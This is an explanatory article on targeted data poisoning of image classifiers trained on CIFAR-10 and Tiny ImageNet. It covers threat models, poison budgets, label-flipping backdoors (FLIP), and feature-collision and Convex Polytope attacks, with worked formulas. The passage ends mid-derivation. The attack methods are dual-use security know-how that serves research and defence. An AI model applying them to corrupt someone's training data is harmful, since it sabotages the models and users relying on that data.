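# Data poisoning of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

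## The two datasets and how classifiers are trained on them

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the attacker often wants it to misclassify just one picture, such as labeling a particular photograph of a dog as "frog", while classifying all others as usual. The added or altered training images are called poisons, the photograph of the dog is the target image, and "frog" is the adversarial label.

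Researchers often use two small datasets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, to compare data poisoning attacks. CIFAR-10 came from a project on learning visual features and Tiny ImageNet from a university course, so neither was built for security research.

### CIFAR-10

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. It holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 images are for training, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 are for testing. The classes do not overlap, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks.

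CIFAR-10's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that groups at MIT and New York University assembled over six months. They queried several search engines for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank the images to 32×32 pixels. Each image's label was the search term that had found it. Krizhevsky, who called these labels extremely unreliable in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), paid students to clean up a subset.

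Each student was assigned one class and reviewed the images found under that word and under narrower words (for "ship", these included "cargo ship" and "frigate"), rejecting those that did not belong. Students kept an image if a person would probably name the class when asked what was in the picture, if it looked like a photograph, and if it showed a single prominent object, even at an odd angle or partly hidden. Students were instructed that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and they were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label again and removed near-duplicates. This is careful work by the standards of image datasets, but it only checks whether the label matches the picture, so a poisoned image that still looks like a frog and is labeled "frog" would pass.

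In 2020 Abeba Birhane, a doctoral researcher at University College Dublin and the Irish software research centre Lero, found racist and misogynistic labels in the parent collection. Its makers took it offline, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies (VentureBeat, *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*). In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they attributed the problem to the automatic collection of images using WordNet nouns. They said they had not repaired the dataset by hand because it had too many images and people can find it difficult to recognise what a 32×32-pixel image shows. CIFAR-10 has images of the same size, but it has its own labels and ten innocuous classes, and it stayed in circulation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists it with a note that the larger collection has been retracted.

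### Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet started as coursework for CS231n, a Stanford class on computer vision. The class's *Course Project* page offered the Tiny ImageNet Challenge to students who could not think of their own project, with a server to score their predictions and a class leaderboard. Poisoning papers usually cite Le and Yang's 2015 report for the course as the dataset's source.

Tiny ImageNet is drawn from the part of ImageNet used in an annual recognition competition. That part has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet's makers collected the pictures from the web and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. Tiny ImageNet keeps 200 of the classes and shrinks the pictures to 64×64 pixels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class, for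 totals of 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000. The organisers released the test images without labels, so anyone who cannot use their server has to measure accuracy on the validation images.

### From labelled images to a trained network

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue brightness of its 1,024 pixels. Its label is another whole number, from 0 to 9. A classifier has to predict the label from the 3,072 numbers.

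Modern classifiers do this with a neural network, a stack of layers whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. All the layers before the last form the feature extractor. It turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers f(x), the image's features; in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in poisoning research, there are 512 of them. The last layer then computes one score per class k, a weighted sum of the features:

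s_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

With 512 features and ten classes, this last layer has 5,130 parameters, a small fraction of the network's total. The softmax function, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an image whose label y it knows. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p_y. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, lists how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight, and the training program calculates it by working backwards from the last layer. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, averaged over a batch of B images:

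w ← w − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(x_i, y_i; w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each training image affects the finished model mainly through its own term in this sum. A poisoner can therefore influence the model by changing x_i, which changes the gradient even if the label y_i stays correct.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) sets out a benchmark training recipe that later papers still follow. For CIFAR-10, it uses batches of 128 images and 200 epochs (passes through the training set), or about 391 steps per epoch and 78,000 in total. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

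The recipe includes data augmentation, which means that the program slightly changes the images each time it uses them. It flips some left to right and crops them at random, which shifts the content by a few pixels. The labels stay valid, since a mirrored horse is still a horse, and the training data in effect becomes more varied. The same ResNet-18 reached 87.1% test accuracy without augmentation and 95.0% with it. The program also augments the poisoned images, so it often mirrors or shifts the pattern that an attacker has worked out pixel by pixel.

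At the end of training, the ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its training images correctly. A network that fits its training data this closely will also fit a few strange examples.

### Training from scratch and transfer learning

In training from scratch, every weight starts at a random value and the network learns from the poisoned dataset alone. Transfer learning takes a feature extractor that somebody has already trained on other images, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer on the new data. (Some papers use the term for retraining all the layers from a pretrained start, which is a rather different situation for an attacker.)

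People use transfer learning because it works with little data. Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a related dataset whose 100 classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's, then trained them on only 250 images per CIFAR-10 class, 2,500 in all. ResNet-18 reached 80.4% accuracy this way, compared with 59.7% when trained from scratch on the same images. For Tiny ImageNet, they pretrained on the first 100 classes and trained the new last layer on the other 100.

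When the feature extractor is frozen, every image's features are fixed before the victim's training begins, so an attacker with a copy of the extractor can calculate them exactly. When the network is trained from scratch, the features change throughout the 78,000 training steps, and the poisons themselves affect how they change.

### What a perturbation bound of 8/255 allows

An attacker who wants poisons to pass for ordinary photographs has to limit how far each one departs from its base image, the clean training image from which it is made. The perturbation bound, written ε, caps the change in every single colour value:

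|poison value − base value| ≤ ε, for every colour value in the image

A bound of 8/255 means 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range. For a purple pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Each value has 17 options, so the pixel can take 17³ = 4,913 colours, all close to the original purple, out of the 16.8 million that three such numbers can encode. Values near the ends of the scale have less room to change. For example, a red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0.

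The bound applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker may shift all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or all 12,288 in a Tiny ImageNet picture, each in whichever direction helps. These small shifts can add up to a large change inside the network. If part of the network computes a weighted sum of the colour values, the attacker can raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each value that has a negative one, which moves the sum by up to ε times the total of the absolute weights.

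Schwarzschild and colleagues took the 8/255 limit from research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters at test time rather than in the training set. Earlier poisoning papers allowed larger changes. One attack used 25.5/255, a tenth of the full range, and when the benchmark reproduced it, a poison made from an airplane image was extremely noisy. Even the 8/255 limit is a numerical convention that only approximates what a person would notice.

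### Why researchers stay with small datasets

Testing a poisoning attack takes a lot of computation because a classifier must be trained on the poisoned data before anyone can tell whether the attack worked. For an attack on one target image, the experimenter makes the poisons, trains a classifier and checks one prediction, so each trial yields a single success or failure. Estimating a success rate therefore takes many trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 per setting, but only 25 when training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, so that laboratories with modest resources could run the benchmark. Fewer trials make the estimate less precise. The standard error of a rate p over N trials is √(p(1−p)/N), so a measured 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 10 with 25.

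More detailed questions need far more runs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which images are easy to attack. One experiment on CIFAR-10 used 100 target images from each of the ten classes, tried all nine wrong labels for each image and repeated every attack with eight random starting points, for a total of 72,000 attack runs. This would have been impractical on full-size ImageNet, where training one strong model took several months on a graphics processor, according to *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). Hardware has improved a lot since then, but 72,000 runs could still take a great deal of computation.

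Results from small datasets are less certain to hold for large ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the best learning rates stayed much the same as images and networks grew, but they studied ordinary training, not attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged a CIFAR-10 training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned, some attacks grew stronger and others weaker.

### How the two datasets differ for an attacker

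| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32×32 | 64×64 |
| Classes | 10 | 200 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| One class as a share of the training set | 10% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy without poisons, 2021 benchmark | 94.96% (ResNet-18) | 58.72% (VGG16) |

The number of images per class determines how large a share of a class a poison budget represents. In the attacks that the benchmark covers, all the base images come from one class, usually that of the adversarial label. When a network trains from scratch, the benchmark allows 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of one class. On Tiny ImageNet it allows 250, which is only 0.25% of the training set but half of one class.

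More classes also mean more possible attacks. There are nine possible wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image and 199 for a Tiny ImageNet image, and some are easier to confuse with the correct label than others. Krizhevsky's 2009 classifier, for example, often mistook cats for dogs but rarely mistook animals for vehicles.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's error of about 5% is slightly below the roughly 6% that Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite for a trained human, so the clean model nearly always classifies a randomly chosen target image correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean model gets about two images in five wrong. A ResNet-34 did no better there (58.1% accuracy), so the choice of network does not explain the gap. The networks classified 99.98% of their training images correctly, but they generalise poorly from 500 small pictures per class. Experimenters therefore have to check that an apparently successful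 attack is not a mistake the model would have made anyway.

Both datasets remain in regular use. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and a smaller set of experiments on Tiny ImageNet. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering out poisons, calls the pair "standard benchmarks in the data-poisoning literature". Its undefended models scored about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% on Tiny ImageNet, hardly different from 2021. Han and colleagues used the same two network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG16, and followed the 2021 benchmark's protocol for these attacks, so the similar scores don't show that image recognition has stalled.

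## The threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe and can slightly alter a small part of the training set. A human looks through the training images, sees nothing odd and gives the altered ones their correct labels. The victim, meaning whoever trains on the poisoned data, trains the system, tests it as usual and puts it into service. The system appears to work, but it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

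### Poisoning and adversarial examples

In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the training set but not the test image. This differs from an attack with adversarial examples, where the attacker alters the test image to fool a model that is already trained.

Which of these is possible depends on what the attacker can access. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, which rules out adversarial examples, but it can send its own emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. Face recognition at a staffed entrance poses a similar problem, because a guard would notice anyone tampering with what the camera records.

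A poisoner has much less control than someone making an adversarial example against a known model, who can try a change, look at the prediction and try again. The poisoner has to choose the target image and get the poisons into the dataset before training starts, and has to predict how they will affect somebody else's training run.

### Goals, and what counts as success

An attacker may want to change the prediction for one image, make the model respond to a trigger in any image, or lower the model's overall accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls these targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks.

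| | Alters training data | Alters test image | Predictions the attacker wants to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | That of the altered image |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | That of one chosen image, or a few |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding the trigger | Those of all images with the trigger |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Yes | No | As many as possible |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker's goals with two sets of inputs: those on which the attacker wants errors and those on which the model should perform as before. In a targeted attack, the second set contains nearly all inputs, so the victim sees little change. Misclassifying one more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than accuracy varies between ordinary training runs. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy across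 the test set, so the first routine accuracy test reveals it.

A targeted attack usually counts as a success only if the poisoned model gives the target image the label the attacker chose, not just any wrong label. If the attacker wants a dog classified as "frog" and the model predicts "cat", Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, count a failure, as do Xu and colleagues. This standard fits the luggage example, where the attacker gains nothing if the system mistakes one forbidden object for another.

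### The attack as a two-level optimisation

Written as mathematics, a targeted attack is one minimisation inside another:

choose P to minimise ℓ(x_t, y_adv; w*(P)),

where w*(P) is the w that minimises (1/N) · Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i; w)

Here x_t is the target image, y_adv is the adversarial label and P is the set of poisons. The sum runs over all N training images x_i and their labels y_i, including the poisons. As before, w stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss, so w*(P) are the weights the victim gets by training on a dataset that contains P. A clean-label attack also requires every poison to keep its correct label and stay within the perturbation bound ε.

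The victim solves the lower problem, and the attacker solves the upper one. Suppose a clean model gives the dog a 0.001 probability of being a frog. The attacker's loss is then −log 0.001, or about 6.9. If training on the poisons raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the attack has succeeded. The upper problem has no term for keeping the model accurate on other images. The attacker hardly needs one, because the victim already trains the model to classify the mostly clean dataset correctly.

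The problem is hard to solve directly. To evaluate one set of poisons, the attacker would have to train a network on it, which takes 78,000 steps under the benchmark recipe. Trial and error is impractical because 500 CIFAR-10 poisons contain 1,536,000 colour values, so the attacker needs a gradient that shows how the upper loss would change with each value. But the poisons affect that loss only through w*(P), as Xu and colleagues point out. A changed pixel alters the first training step that uses the image, which alters the weights at every later step, and computing an exact gradient requires following this effect through the whole run. In the setting that Huang and colleagues used, that would mean tracing about 100,000 steps, with numerical errors building up.

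The victim's starting weights and batch order are random, so even an attacker who knows the training program cannot predict them. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single network overfit to its weights at that point in training and failed to steer newly initialized networks. The formula treats w*(P) as one definite set of weights, but a deep network has many sets that fit its training data about equally well. The attacker therefore needs a low loss on average over the training runs the victim might carry out.

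Practical attacks therefore replace the lower-level problem with an approximation that takes less compute, such as using a fixed feature extractor or simulating only a few training steps.

### What the attacker alters and knows

The attacker may be able to alter labels, pixels or both. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could spot poisoned CIFAR-10 data. People were good but not perfect at spotting changed labels, and did little better than chance when only the pixels had changed. This is the practical reason for the interest in clean-label attacks.

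Another choice is whether the poisons are added to the clean images or replace some of them. An outsider who uploads pictures to the web can only add to a dataset. Most research on targeted attacks instead alters images already in the dataset, which keeps the classes the same size. For example, Huang and colleagues' formula describes added poisons, but their CIFAR-10 experiments altered the first few images of a class. Xu and colleagues note that replacement is somewhat easier for the attacker because it also removes clean images. Replacing 500 of the 5,000 frog images leaves 4,500 clean ones and makes poisons 10% of the class, while adding 500 poisons keeps all 5,000 clean images and lowers that share to 9.1%.

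Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box, but these terms cover quite different situations. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the clean training data, the network design and the training procedure, but not the victim's random starting weights. In the setting Geiping and colleagues call grey-box, the attacker knows the network design but neither the starting weights nor the random batches and augmentation. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows all of the model's weights but none of the victim's training data. Knowing the weights is plausible for transfer learning, since many people build on the same few public feature extractors.

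A black-box attacker usually trains a substitute network on similar data, makes poisons that work against it, and hopes they also work against the victim's network. Xu and colleagues warn that attacks transferred this way are much less successful, and use white-box attacks to measure the worst case.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has the victim's test set, which is often proprietary. A targeted attacker needs only one test image, but according to Cinà and colleagues, poisons made for one image should not be expected to work on others, even of the same class. In CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker has the exact target image, whereas an attacker targeting a luggage scanner would have to guess how the bag will lie on the belt.

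### Counting the poison budget

Researchers usually state the poison budget as a share of the training set, such as the benchmark's 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.25% on Tiny ImageNet. These percentages can mislead when all the poisons come from one class, as they usually do. In a dataset whose classes are all the same size,

share of the training set = share of the class / number of classes

CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of equal size, so an attacker who alters 10% of one class uses a budget of 1% of the training set. In a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, altering 10% of one class takes a budget of only 0.01%. This budget is a hundred times smaller as a percentage, but the same share of the victim's training images in that class is poisoned.

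Class size also limits the budget of an attack that alters images from only one class. A 1% budget on Tiny ImageNet would be 1,000 images, and no class there has more than 500. Geiping and colleagues attacked models trained on the full-size ImageNet by altering 0.1% of the training images, all with the adversarial label. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.1% is as many images as an average class holds. The attack is still notable, but the attacker controls more or less all of the victim's training images for one class, such as Labrador retrievers.

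The dataset's total size also matters, which is why Schwarzschild and colleagues rejected the percentage as a basis for comparing attacks. Reporting both the number of poisoned images and their share of the dataset is more informative than reporting either alone.

### Inserting the target image with the wrong label

If the attacker may add any image with any label, the two-level problem has an almost trivial solution, which is to add the target image itself to the training set with the adversarial label. The victim's training loss then includes the term ℓ(x_t, y_adv; w), the loss that the attacker wants to minimise, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

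A single such image is only 0.002% of a CIFAR-10-sized training set of 50,000 images, but the ordinary images do not drown it out, because deep networks can memorise exceptions. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of an image's assigned label is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. For an ordinary frog that the network already recognises with p = 0.999, this is −0.001, so the frog barely affects the weights. For the dog labelled "frog", with p = 0.001, it is −0.999, which is about a thousand times as large in magnitude, and the dog is used again in each of the 200 epochs. By the end of training, the benchmark's ResNet-18 got only about five of its training images wrong.

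Anyone who looks at the poison in this attack sees a dog labelled "frog". Shafahi and colleagues note that the attack fails whenever human reviewers label each training image by its appearance. If a reviewer corrects the label to "dog" and keeps the picture, the model trains on the target image with the right answer, which makes the error the attacker wants less likely. Software can also check labels by comparing each one with those of similar images. A clean-label attack has to produce much the same effect on the weights with images that pass these checks.

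### Changing nothing but labels

Some attackers control only the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes colluding workers on an annotation marketplace, such as the one that supplied ImageNet's labels, who receive clean images and deliberately mislabel some of them. Unlike in the insertion attack, the target image never enters the training set, so the attacker has to change the model's prediction for it by mislabelling other images.

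*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many labels an attacker must change to make a two-class linear classifier mislabel a chosen target. Such a classifier predicts one class if the weighted sum w · x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. The paper defines a dataset's robustness as the smallest number of label changes for which some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and also gives the target the adversarial label. In one example, changing two of the 1,404 training labels is enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

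Gupta and colleagues proved that finding this number is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so they computed lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true number, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset also works within each part.

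They used the insertion attack to calculate the upper bound. They added many copies of the target with the adversarial label, trained a linear classifier and counted the original training examples that it misclassified. Relabelling only those examples to match the classifier's predictions gives a dataset that it fits perfectly without the copies.

On 15 datasets, the upper bound averaged between 1% and 31% of the training labels. The high figures are partly due to data that no linear classifier fits well, since the count includes examples that the classifier would get wrong without any attack. The low figures make the attack look easier than it is, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, not that the victim's training will find it. For the digits, the method changed 11 labels on average, but classifiers trained on the result gave the target the adversarial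 label only 17% of the time. For two kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, it changed about 1,390 of 10,800 labels and succeeded 98% of the time. The lower bounds were often close to zero, so the true minimum could be far smaller than either count.

The same definition would say little about a deep network, which can fit every clean label and still call one unseen image almost anything. No label changes would be necessary for such a set of weights to exist. What matters there is which weights training arrives at, and Jha and colleagues attacked this directly. Their method, FLIP, installs a backdoor without putting the trigger into any training image:

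1. The attacker privately trains networks on ordinary backdoor poisons, which carry the trigger and a wrong label, and saves the weights along the way.
2. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would move the weights in nearly the same direction at each step. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
3. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose mixtures lean most strongly towards a wrong class and gives them that class as their label.

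Changing 1,000 labels, 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, made the victim's network give the adversarial label to 99.4% of test images with the trigger and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points. Anyone who checks the labels can see the wrong ones, but they need not form an obvious group. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) breaks down 1,500 label changes made by FLIP and meant to make trucks be classified as deer. Of these, 1,209 used the label "deer" and 1,297 were on pictures of trucks, so a curator who reviewed only the trucks would miss the other 203.

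### From support vector machines to clean-label attacks

Early work on poisoning mostly concerned simpler models and overall accuracy. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, allowing for some errors. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert this kind of learning. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) worked out in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* which labels to change to do the most damage under a fixed budget.

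The attacker can do better by also designing the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) copied a training example, flipped its label, and repeatedly moved the copy in the direction that most increased the model's errors on a separate set of examples. This is also a two-level problem, but it is tractable because a support vector machine's solution changes smoothly when one training point moves a little. Biggio and colleagues could therefore calculate the gradient exactly, without tracing it through a long training run.

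They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected with so few images. The changes to the poisoned images were easy to see. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it began to resemble a 1.

In 2017, researchers turned to attacks on single predictions and on neural networks. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, credit Burkard and Lagesse with the first study of targeted poisoning, which again used support vector machines. Also in 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to differentiate through the training of neural networks. According to Huang and colleagues, this did not work for deep networks, and Muñoz-González's team concluded that neural networks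 resist poisoning better than other models.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a way around the long calculation. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if a training image changed slightly, without retraining:

−(1/N) · ∇_w ℓ(test image)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_x ∇_w ℓ(training image)

The formula's last factor describes how a small change in each pixel x alters the training image's gradient. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the altered gradient into a shift of the final weights. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test image. The estimate is reliable when the training loss has a single smooth minimum, which is roughly true when only the last layer is trained.

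Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. It had a frozen feature extractor and a new last layer, trained on 900 pictures of each animal. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they looked for an imperceptible change to the training set that would reverse the prediction. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 test images, or 57%. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

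In Koh and Liang's experiment, the changes to the poisoned images were so small that rounding the pixels to whole colour values would have restored the originals. An attacker would therefore have had to deliver the poisons in a format that stores finer colour values than ordinary image files do, which makes the experiment more a proof of concept than a usable attack. Koh and Liang called it the first attack of its kind on an otherwise accurate neural network.

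A year later, Shafahi and colleagues coined the term "clean-label attack". They used the same task and network and added one poison to the 1,800 training images, making up 0.06% of the resulting set. The poison looked like a picture of one class, but the feature extractor gave it nearly the same features as the target image from the other class. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the model's accuracy on other test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

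The comparison with Koh and Liang's 57% is not exact, because Shafahi and colleagues added an image instead of altering one and allowed larger changes to its pixels. They also point out that the task was unusually favourable to the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it was bound to fit the poison.

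## Poisoning a classifier whose feature extractor is fixed

Transfer learning makes the attacker's two-level problem much easier, because every image's features stay fixed while the victim trains the last layer. That layer is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat, and the attacker only has to make correctly labeled poisons that move the boundary past the target image. The three main clean-label attacks for this setting are feature collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope.

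### Feature collision

The 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues makes a poison that looks like one image and has the features of another. Suppose the target image x_t shows a fish and the adversarial label is "dog". The attacker picks a picture of a dog as the base image x_b and solves

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β · ‖x − x_b‖²

As before, f(x) is the features of x, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the fish, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the dog's.

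The number β balances the two terms. A very large β keeps the poison so close to the base image that it retains a dog's features and doesn't help the attacker. If β is very small, parts of the fish may be visible, and a human labeller might notice them. Shafahi and colleagues tuned β until the poison looked realistic, using smaller values for base images with more pixels.

They started from the base image and repeated two steps, where λ is a step size:

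1. Move the pixels in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's: x̂ = x − λ · ∇‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖².
2. Pull the result back towards the base image: x = (x̂ + λβ · x_b) / (1 + λβ).

The second step takes a weighted average of x̂ and the base image. With λβ = 0.25, for example, the new image is 80% x̂ and 20% base image. An attacker who must keep the perturbation within a bound ε can drop the β term and instead clip every colour value to within ε of the base image after each step.

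A picture of a dog can have a fish's features because small pixel changes add up inside the network. Koh and Liang measured this for their own poisons in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The poisons moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre when measured in pixels, but by roughly the full average distance when measured in features.

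A last layer trained on clean data would classify the poison as a fish. But the poison is labeled "dog" in the training set, so it has a high loss, and training adjusts the last layer until the poison's features are on the dog side of the boundary. The target's features are almost in the same place, so they usually end up on the dog side too. Training doesn't correct this, because the target is not in the training set. In a two-class problem, the attack always works if the poison's features are closer to the target's than to the new boundary.

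### The dog-versus-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues used feature collision in the dog-versus-fish experiment described earlier, where a single poison image caused the target to be misclassified in all 1,099 attacks. The feature extractor was Inception, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the targets were 698 dogs and 401 fish. The poisoned models gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images was 99.5% without a poison, and no attack lowered it by more than 0.4 percentage points.

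The poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. This had little effect on other images because ordinary images vary very little in some directions of the 2,048-dimensional feature space, so the boundary can tilt a long way in those directions without crossing many clean images. Koh and Liang noticed that their attack moved training images in such directions. Most of the rotation happened in the first of the 100 epochs, so the attack probably doesn't depend on long training.

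The result also held when Shafahi and colleagues changed the setup. Any base image worked, although higher-resolution images needed fewer steps. The attack still had a 100% success rate when they limited the poison's perturbation to 2/255. It had the same success rate when they added cats as a third class and tested 100 target images.

Shafahi and colleagues caution that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their last layer was bound to fit the poison because fitting the labels was like solving 1,801 equations, one for each training image, with 2,048 unknown weights. Adding a third class makes this even easier, since it raises the number of weights to 6,144 but the number of training images to only 2,701.

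However, having more weights than training images does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the last layer has 5,120 weights and is trained on 2,500 images, yet feature collision succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Fitting the poison helps the attacker only if the poison's features are close enough to the target's. The attacker probably has much less room to match those features in a 32×32 image with a perturbation bound of 8/255 than in a full-size photograph.

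### A worked example with two features

Suppose an extractor gives each image only two features, z₁ and z₂. The clean training set has two dogs with features (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two fish with features (4, 0) and (4, 2). Assume that training finds the boundary with the widest margin, as a support vector machine does. The clean boundary is the vertical line z₁ = 2, with dogs on the left and fish on the right. The target is a fish with features (3.1, 4.1), which the model classifies correctly.

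The attacker now adds a poison that looks like a dog but has features (3, 4). The old boundary would put it among the fish, so training has to find a new one. The widest-margin boundary for the five images is

4z₁ − 3z₂ = 5

The model classifies images with a value above 5 as fish and the rest as dogs. The clean fish have values of 16 and 10, and the clean dogs have 0 and −6, so the model still classifies all four correctly. The poison has a value of 0, so the model classifies it as a dog, which matches its label. The target's value is 4 × 3.1 − 3 × 4.1 = 0.1, so the model also classifies it as a dog. The boundary has rotated by about 37 degrees.

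The attack becomes harder if the training set also contains a clean fish near the target. If there is one at (3, 5), the boundary must pass between that fish and the poison, so it becomes 5z₁ + z₂ = 19.5. The left side equals 19 for the poison, which the model still classifies as a dog, and 19.6 for the target, which it correctly classifies as a fish. The attack fails even though the poison is closer to the target than any other training image is.

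Suppose the attacker replaces this poison with two others, at (2.9, 5.1) and (3.3, 3.1). Each is about seven times as far from the target as the single poison was, but the target lies halfway between them. The new boundary is 5z₁ + z₂ = 19.8. For the target, 5z₁ + z₂ is 19.6, so the classifier labels it a dog.

| Training set | Boundary (fish have higher values) | Target's value | Prediction for the target |
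|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean images | z₁ = 2 | 3.1 | Fish |
| Four clean images, poison at (3, 4) | 4z₁ − 3z₂ = 5 | 0.1 | Dog |
| The same, plus a clean fish at (3, 5) | 5z₁ + z₂ = 19.5 | 19.6 | Fish |
| Five clean images, poisons at (2.9, 5.1) and (3.3, 3.1) | 5z₁ + z₂ = 19.8 | 19.6 | Dog |

### Convex Polytope: surrounding the target

The pair of poisons works because of a general property of linear classifiers: if one gives the same label to several points, it must give that label to any weighted average of them. Let z_1, …, z_k be the poisons' features, a the adversarial label and r any other class. Write D_r(z) = (w_a − w_r) · z + (b_a − b_r) for the amount by which the score of a exceeds the score of r. Take any coefficients c_j that are zero or positive and add up to one. Then:

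D_r(Σ c_j z_j) = Σ c_j D_r(z_j), because D_r is linear apart from a constant and the c_j add up to one.

Every D_r(z_j) is positive, so the sum is positive for every r, and the weighted average gets label a.

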